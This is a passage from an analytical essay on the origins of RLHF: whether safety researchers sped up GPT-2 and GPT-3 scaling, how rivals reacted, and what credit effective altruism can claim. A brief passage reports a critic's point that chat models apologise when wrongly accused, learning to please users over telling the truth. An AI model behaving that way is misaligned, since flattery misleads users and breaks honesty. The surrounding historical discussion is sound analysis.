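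The wish to forecast AI progress explains why researchers studied scaling better than it explains why they built GPT-3. In January 2020, several months before GPT-3, Kaplan, Amodei and others published "scaling laws", which describe how a language model's performance improves as its developers add data, computing power and parameters. Building GPT-3 made this forecast more convincing, but a team that wanted only to warn people could have stopped at the forecast, or shown it privately to governments. Publishing it also gave other companies a reason to spend more, since they could estimate how much their models would improve. Amodei's own group acted on the forecast too. A colleague who left OpenAI with him told Hao that they were "on a clock", because the cost of training a leading model would keep rising.

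RLHF was therefore a real reason for making GPT-2 larger, but probably a minor reason for making GPT-3 as large as it was.

### How rivals reacted

GPT-3 got the attention of researchers elsewhere. After OpenAI began selling access to it in June 2020, Hao reports, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders wouldn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Facebook asked for more resources but failed to interest their managers, so they put together what computing power they could find. Chinese companies treated large language models as one project among many.

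DeepMind moved earlier, and a safety researcher helped persuade it. Geoffrey Irving, who had set up OpenAI's team for applying RLHF to language models, joined DeepMind in October 2019. Soon afterward, before GPT-3 was public, he circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI that argued for scaling up language models. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into them. Irving's memo is the most direct case in Hao's account of a safety researcher taking the case for scaling to a competitor.

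Hao concludes that no other company spent vast sums on scaling until after ChatGPT. That may be right, but other organisations had already begun research on it. *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, a note Gwern wrote about two years after GPT-3 appeared, reports that several organisations had trained their own equivalents of the model, that Facebook was releasing one to the public, and that DeepMind and Google Brain were making scaling a priority.

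Ellen's argument depends on rivals being both easily provoked and unlikely to act by themselves, which is hard to reconcile. If Google's executives were unimpressed by GPT-3, it did little to start a race between companies. But executives who were unimpressed by a working GPT-3 were also very unlikely to pay for such a model before seeing one. The argument is more convincing when applied to OpenAI itself, which had a strong enough model to turn into ChatGPT in 2022 only because it had begun scaling early.

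### Whether others would have scaled anyway

Google was the obvious candidate because its researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network used in every GPT model, and one of them, Noam Shazeer, was already talking about trillion-parameter models in 2017. David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI before moving to Google, said in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* (2024) that he woke up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3. He assumed that Shazeer was doing the same work with more computing power and would finish first.

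At Google, Luan found out why the company hadn't beaten OpenAI. Each researcher had credits to spend on computing, so anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up theirs. Luan believed that if managers had given Shazeer half of the company's AI chips, Google "would have destroyed us". Google had the idea and the equipment but lacked a way to concentrate its effort. A company can fix that quickly once it wants to, but nobody knows when Google would have wanted to without OpenAI's example.

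In February 2020, Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion parameters. That was about eleven times as many as the 1.5 billion in GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced a year earlier. At that pace, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion early in 2021, less than a year after OpenAI did. This is a rough check, since two models are too few to establish a trend and Microsoft may have built its model partly because it had seen GPT-2. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with Ellen's claim that only Amodei and his collaborators were scaling up transformers on a massive scale.

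Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That guess is about the whole company, but Ellen then credits Amodei's circle with removing most of the obstacles. If the safety researchers had refused to take part, OpenAI would still have had Radford, Sutskever, Brockman and Altman, soon Microsoft's money, and leaders who wanted the work done. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* summarises a 2026 article by Keach Hagey that describes Brockman and Amodei struggling over control of the language-model projects.

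But Amodei's group clearly mattered. They trained the larger versions of GPT-2, and Amodei pushed for a huge GPT-3 when many colleagues preferred smaller steps. Without them, OpenAI might well have done what those colleagues preferred. That could plausibly have delayed large language models by several months to two years, and possibly longer if Google had remained stalled and Microsoft had lost interest. Only part of this delay would be due to RLHF, since Amodei had other reasons to build larger models.

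Ellen thinks the group should have refused to scale up GPT-1 and looked for allies to stop anyone else from doing so. Amodei recalled in the co-founders' conversation that he and Christiano did eventually discuss capping scaling until researchers solved certain safety problems. They had that discussion in late 2022, more than two years after GPT-3 came out, and the idea grew into Anthropic's policy of requiring stronger safeguards as models become more capable.

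A delay might also have made later progress more abrupt, as Christiano argued about withholding RLHF. In the version of this argument common at OpenAI in its early years, this would happen because chips would keep improving during the delay. Christiano said that in hindsight this effect seemed real. He guessed that it outweighed all the extra direct work the AI safety community would have done if progress had been slower five years earlier. Ellen replied that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more, so scaling early adds to the supply instead of using it up. Altman's later attempt to raise money for new chip factories supports Ellen, at least in suggesting that OpenAI's leaders were not trying to keep the stock of unused computing small.

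### What the recollections can prove

Amodei offered his remark about RLHF as a justification, though critics quote it as an admission. He added that Anthropic's founders still believed in this "intertwinement" of safety and scaling. Anthropic builds some of the world's most capable models and defends this partly by arguing that safety research needs them, so a history in which safety research required GPT-2 and GPT-3 suits the company. Its image also matters to its business. Hagey's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* describes a brand strategy that presents Anthropic as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. The remark equally suits Ellen, who wants to show that safety research backfired.

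None of the other witnesses is neutral. Some of the people who described OpenAI's decisions to Hao had left after a bitter quarrel, and Luan was explaining how his team beat a much richer company. But their interests differ, so the points they agree on deserve some confidence. Hao and Luan both describe Sutskever as a strong believer in scale, and Amodei says that Sutskever influenced him.

Recollections like these can establish that a motive existed, especially when a record from the time supports them, as Amodei's 2019 interview does. They are much weaker evidence of how much the motive mattered. "The whole reason" may be an exaggeration, since it was said in a relaxed conversation with old friends and conflicts with other reasons that Amodei and his co-founders have given. Recollections also can't show what Google would have done if OpenAI had stopped at GPT-1.

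OpenAI's internal papers from 2018 to 2020 would be a better test. If GPT-3 was built mainly for RLHF, the proposals for it should list what a model had to be able to do before human feedback became useful, and should allocate computing power and labellers to that work. If it was built to stay ahead, they should cover what competitors were likely to build and when. The requests for computing power, the correspondence with Microsoft and Irving's memo would help too.

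The timing of OpenAI's releases is weak evidence that human feedback was not the main reason for building GPT-3. OpenAI sold access to the ordinary GPT-3 from June 2020 and didn't announce InstructGPT until January 2022. But Amodei had wanted to hold GPT-3 back, and he left before OpenAI finished InstructGPT, so the gap is better evidence of the company's priorities than of his. The most useful documents for judging whether large language models would otherwise have arrived later are probably Google's records of who asked for computing power to train giant language models before GPT-3 and who turned them down.

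## The origin story in arguments about effective altruism and the safety field

Scott Alexander published a list of effective altruism's achievements in November 2023, when the movement was in the news for its failures. Its best-known donor, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, had turned out to be a fraud. OpenAI's board, which included people close to the movement, had just fired Sam Altman and then taken him back. The list began with about 200,000 lives saved, mostly from malaria. The first entry under AI was "Developed RLHF", which Alexander called "widely considered the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT".

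Alexander counted an achievement if effective altruists had paid for it or done the work. He also admitted to "slightly conflating EA, rationalism, and AI doomerism". Rationalism is the movement around the LessWrong forum that tries to improve how people reason, and doomerism is a half-joking name for the belief that AI will probably end in disaster. Many people belong to all three groups, but some belong to only one. Conflating them makes Alexander's rule generous, because it credits effective altruism with work by people who may never have called themselves effective altruists, even if the movement didn't pay for it.

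Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on AI risk, replied that the RLHF entry was "needless to say controversial in the AI safety community". He was questioning whether RLHF had done good, not who had developed it. He complained that Alexander had made little attempt to compare the size of the AI achievements or to show that they were beneficial overall. That matters to people who think AI might cause human extinction, as many of the most committed effective altruists do. The two hundred thousand lives on the list equal 0.0025% of a world population of eight billion, so raising the risk of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points would cancel them out, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. Lifland used this comparison to discuss the dismissal of Altman, but it applies equally to RLHF.

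Another reader defended Alexander, saying that he was writing for sceptics, such as the journalist Ezra Klein, and was entitled to argue from their premises. Lifland partly agreed, but he was uncomfortable with a defence of the movement that relied on claims its most influential members might reject. This is a good objection in the case of RLHF, since the people who worry most about AI are also the most likely to dispute that RLHF was an achievement.

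Critics also complained that Alexander had left out the movement's role in helping OpenAI get started. If effective altruism gets credit for RLHF because it helped fund OpenAI, it should also take some responsibility for OpenAI's other actions. One of Alexander's readers took the entry as a claim about how much influence the movement had. That claim is easier to defend than calling RLHF an achievement, because people could accept it whether they welcomed fast AI progress or feared it.

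### What Aschenbrenner credited to "the safety guys"

Leopold Aschenbrenner brought the story to a wider audience. He had spent a year at OpenAI on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the future of AI. According to Fortune (2025), people in AI safety circles already knew his writing, but to most others he seemed to appear overnight. In a footnote to the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*, he wrote that, ironically, "the safety guys" had invented RLHF, which he called "the biggest breakthrough for enabling AI's commercial success". He thought language models without RLHF were too hard to steer to be usable for most purposes.

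On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said more cautiously that OpenAI's alignment team had "developed" RLHF. That fairly describes the work on language models, though it leaves out DeepMind's part in the 2017 experiment. "Invented" is defensible only if RLHF has to include a neural reward model, because academics had already trained agents on rewards learned from comparisons. His claim about usability is also a little strong, since OpenAI had been selling access to the ordinary GPT-3 for a year and a half before it announced InstructGPT.

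Aschenbrenner wanted more people to work on superalignment, and described its goal as repeating "the success story of RLHF" with a method for stronger systems. He said RLHF itself would not be enough, because a human rater couldn't tell whether a million lines of code, written by an AI in a programming language it had invented, contained a security hole. He saw RLHF's history as a reason for optimism, because researchers had solved a problem of this kind once and could do it again.

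Aschenbrenner had written that RLHF works very well for adding rules such as "don't lie" to current systems. One critic, who doubted that human-level AI was close, objected that this problem had not been solved even once. Chat models often apologise when a user wrongly accuses them of a mistake, the critic noted, which suggests that they have learned to please people rather than tell the truth. Later research on flattery supports the critic on this point.

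*What just happened?*, an essay by someone who worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, gives a more hostile answer. Its author accepts that safety researchers made RLHF work and treats this as the problem. The author sees very little difference between the papers that applied RLHF to language models and "what a prescient capabilities-maximizer would have been doing". Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike had justified RLHF as a first step towards supervising systems too capable for people to judge unaided. The author thinks that, "to a first approximation", the next step never happened.

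The first point is weaker than it looks. Many safety researchers believed that companies would adopt a safe method only if it was as useful as an unsafe one, so their papers would resemble those of someone who cared only about performance. Readers can't infer the researchers' motive from that resemblance. The second point is more damaging because it concerns what the researchers had said they would do next. They published work on debate and amplification, but unlike RLHF, neither has become a standard way to train AI.

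### The six authors of the 2017 paper

How well the RLHF entry meets Alexander's own rule depends first on who did the work. The 2017 paper had six authors, three at OpenAI and three at DeepMind.

Christiano is the clearest case. He had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and was doing substantial alignment research by 2013, according to *What just happened?* Dario Amodei was newer to the subject but was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, disclosed in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that in March 2017 both men were its technical advisers and shared a house with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

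Shane Legg of DeepMind took part in LessWrong in its early days and gave talks on the dangers of advanced AI before he co-founded the company. He later set up its technical safety team, where Leike and Miljan Martic were working by 2019. Tom Brown of OpenAI, the remaining co-author, later co-founded Anthropic, but neither that nor his work on the paper shows what he believed in 2017.

Alexander's broad rule therefore fits the 2017 paper well. At least five of its six authors worked on AI safety around that time or had written or spoken about the dangers of AI. But this puts them in the AI safety community, only one of the three groups that Alexander treated as one. Legg's interest in AI safety is older than the name "effective altruism". The best evidence for effective altruism in particular is Christiano and Amodei's connection with Open Philanthropy. That shows closeness more than belief,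 since people can advise a foundation, or live with its director, without sharing its philosophy.

### Thirty million dollars for a seat on the board

Funding can also satisfy Alexander's rule. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. This was far more than it had given to other groups working on AI risk, but the grant probably played almost no role in the 2017 experiment. Christiano and colleagues posted their results three months later, and Christiano and Amodei were already at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced the grant. The other three authors worked at DeepMind, which belonged to Google.

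The grant gave OpenAI general support, which it could spend as it liked, rather than money for a particular piece of research. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in response. As part of it, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done".

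Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended on this partnership. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important and to have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risk. It also hoped that a closer relationship would make safety research more respectable and improve the careers of people who wanted to do it. OpenAI had originally stressed distributing AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them.

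The grant more plausibly helped the language-model work that followed. Its three years covered the 2019 experiments with GPT-2 and probably much of the work on the 2020 summariser. A board member who favoured alignment research may also have made it easier for the safety team to get staff and computing power. But the grant was general support, pooled with money from OpenAI's other large sources of income, so nobody can trace it to a particular experiment. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Its internal answer, if it wrote one down, would be better evidence than anything now public.

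The personal ties also raise a question about how Open Philanthropy made the decision. It said it had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two companies that best fitted its criteria. Two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed their jobs there but didn't say whether they had advised it on this point.

*Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, a series of brief forum posts, quoted the disclosure in an argument about accountability. Fowler wanted objective outsiders to re-examine potentially every major decision that the people responsible had taken part in, and named Karnofsky and Christiano among those people. Alexander's readers can cite the same ties as evidence that effective altruists helped to develop RLHF. The ties support both arguments equally well, because they show that the people were connected but not whether the results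 were good.

Later grants are harder to check for personal connections. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of its staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important for understanding a grant. The lack of a disclosure therefore doesn't show that a grant involved no personal connections.

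### Different tests, different verdicts

Membership and money are two of several ways to credit a movement with a technique, and the choice of test changes the answer.

| Test | The 2017 experiment | RLHF for language models, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers called themselves effective altruists | Not established for most of the authors | Not established for most of the researchers |
| They belonged to the wider AI safety community | Yes, for most of the authors | Yes, for most of the leaders |
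| Effective altruist money paid for it | Very little, if any | Partly, through general support for OpenAI |
| Concern about AI risk motivated it | Yes, for several authors | Yes, alongside commercial reasons |
| It would have come much later without effective altruism | Unlikely | Possible, but the delay would probably have been short |

Whether researchers call themselves effective altruists is the strictest test and the hardest to apply, because people seldom state their philosophical commitments in machine-learning papers. It can also mislead, because someone might join the movement after doing the work, or do work that has nothing to do with its ideas.

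The motive test also has a gap, because a wish to prevent disaster from AI is a safety motive but not necessarily an effective altruist one. It is an effective altruist motive only if the researcher chose the work because it seemed the best available way to do good. Christiano comes closest to meeting this standard. He asked for research that would advance alignment more than it advanced AI in general, and later defended RLHF by weighing its benefits against the AI progress it might have sped up. *What just happened?* says that this way of choosing research was at first only a background consideration in the safety field. It became much more important as effective altruists brought in the habit of justifying research directly by its consequences.

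If that is right, the movement's main contribution to RLHF may have been a style of reasoning, which the author doesn't think was a good thing. The future could go in so many ways that a clever person can nearly always describe one in which their favourite project helps. Researchers who are under pressure from an employer, or eager to do something important, will tend to find that description convincing. This is a reasonable warning about why people might deceive themselves, but it doesn't prove that any particular researcher did.

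The counterfactual test is the most demanding because it requires two estimates. The first is how much longer RLHF would have taken without the safety researchers, and the second is how likely those researchers would have been to do something else without effective altruism. Suppose that their absence would have delayed RLHF for language models by 18 months, and that there was a one-in-three chance that they wouldn't have done the work without the movement. The movement would then have sped up RLHF by six months in expectation. These figures are illustrative, but the second step can only reduce the estimate, and there is some reason to think it would reduce it a lot. Christiano and Legg were interested in AI risk before Open Philanthropy began funding the subject, and OpenAI had other donors.

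### What the origin story can say about the safety field

People can draw opposite conclusions about the AI safety field from the same history. One is that safety research doesn't depend on effective altruism, since academics with practical aims developed the basic method behind the field's best-known technique. The other is that people and money linked to effective altruism turned a small academic method into a standard one, so the movement is responsible for part of the field's record.

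The first conclusion depends on the assumption that whoever has an idea will also carry it through, which the history of RLHF does little to support. Researchers in Heidelberg had the whole process working on translation in 2018, but they used only 800 rated translations and had no plan to build a general assistant. If most machine-learning researchers thought such training impractical before 2017, as Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, academic work on the method could have stayed small for some time.

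Events at DeepMind support the same conclusion. Irving, a safety researcher, moved there from OpenAI and led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind had plenty of money and many experts in reinforcement learning, but its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said that he had expected the approach to fail because it "seemed too easy". He concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." DeepMind might still have adopted RLHF without Irving, since the Sparrow paper appeared after InstructGPT, which other researchers at the company could have copied.

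The first conclusion also treats one technique as representative of the whole field. Even if effective altruism contributed nothing to RLHF, it might have contributed a great deal to other kinds of safety research. A survey of the field is better evidence. In *AI safety for everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the research literature and found a large amount of work on practical problems with existing systems. They argue that linking AI safety too closely to human extinction could drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons. Their review shows that a good deal of safety research needs neither effective altruism's philosophy nor its central worry. It is much weaker evidence about whether the teams that scaled up RLHF would have existed without them.

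The second conclusion, that the record is partly effective altruism's, assumes that the movement influenced what these people did, and showing that they knew effective altruists isn't enough to establish that. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) offer some support for the assumption in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that ideas from effective altruism, longtermism (the view that protecting the far future should be a priority) and the study of human extinction are foundational to the field. They describe a community held together by online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, whose members have spread into companies, universities and government.

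RLHF did spread through people, as researchers who had worked together at OpenAI took it to DeepMind and Anthropic. *What just happened?* gives a less familiar example from inside OpenAI. By 2021 John Schulman, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was working on WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the internet. Schulman presented it partly as alignment research, because a model that can look things up might be more honest, and several researchers joined for that reason. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and one researcher from the time described it as "WebGPT minus the Web".

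A network of people can explain how a method spread, but the members of this one had more in common than effective altruism. They had been colleagues, they were experts in the same kind of machine learning, and their employers could afford large models. Any of these could also explain why RLHF spread. Giving the movement a large share of the credit would require evidence that it changed a particular decision, for instance that a researcher took a job because of its careers advice, or that Karnofsky persuaded OpenAI's board to protect the safety team's budget.

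The second conclusion is therefore better supported, provided that "partly" means a modest share. Effective altruists who accept it and claim RLHF as part of their record also have to address the charge that safety researchers hastened AI progress. Critics who blame the movement for ChatGPT have to acknowledge that it helped make language models more obedient.

### Disowning the movement afterwards

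Daniela Amodei, by then Anthropic's president, told *Wired* in 2025 that she wasn't an expert on effective altruism and didn't identify with the term, which she thought was rather outdated. *What just happened?* turns against the safety field as a whole. It argues for giving up "alignment research" as a rallying cry and says "AI safety" is now useful mainly as the name of a social cluster.

Such statements do not prove that effective altruism had little to do with RLHF, as the movement's critics may conclude, or that companies are hiding something, as others may. Someone deeply influenced by the movement in 2017 may have good reasons to reject it eight years later, and someone who never belonged to it can truthfully say so. After Bankman-Fried's fraud and the fight over OpenAI's board, a company also had commercial and political reasons to keep its distance, whatever its founders had once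 believed.

The same caution applies to people who want the credit. Alexander was defending a movement under attack, and Aschenbrenner was arguing for more alignment research, so both had reasons to favour the story that safety researchers invented RLHF. Recollections of particular choices would be more useful, such as why someone joined OpenAI's safety team or who first suggested paying contractors for comparisons.

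Daniela Amodei wasn't an author of the 2017 paper, and she told *Wired* how she saw herself in 2025. The relationships that Open Philanthropy disclosed in March 2017 are much better evidence of who was close to effective altruism when the experiment took place. They were disclosed before anyone knew that RLHF would become something to take credit for or disown.
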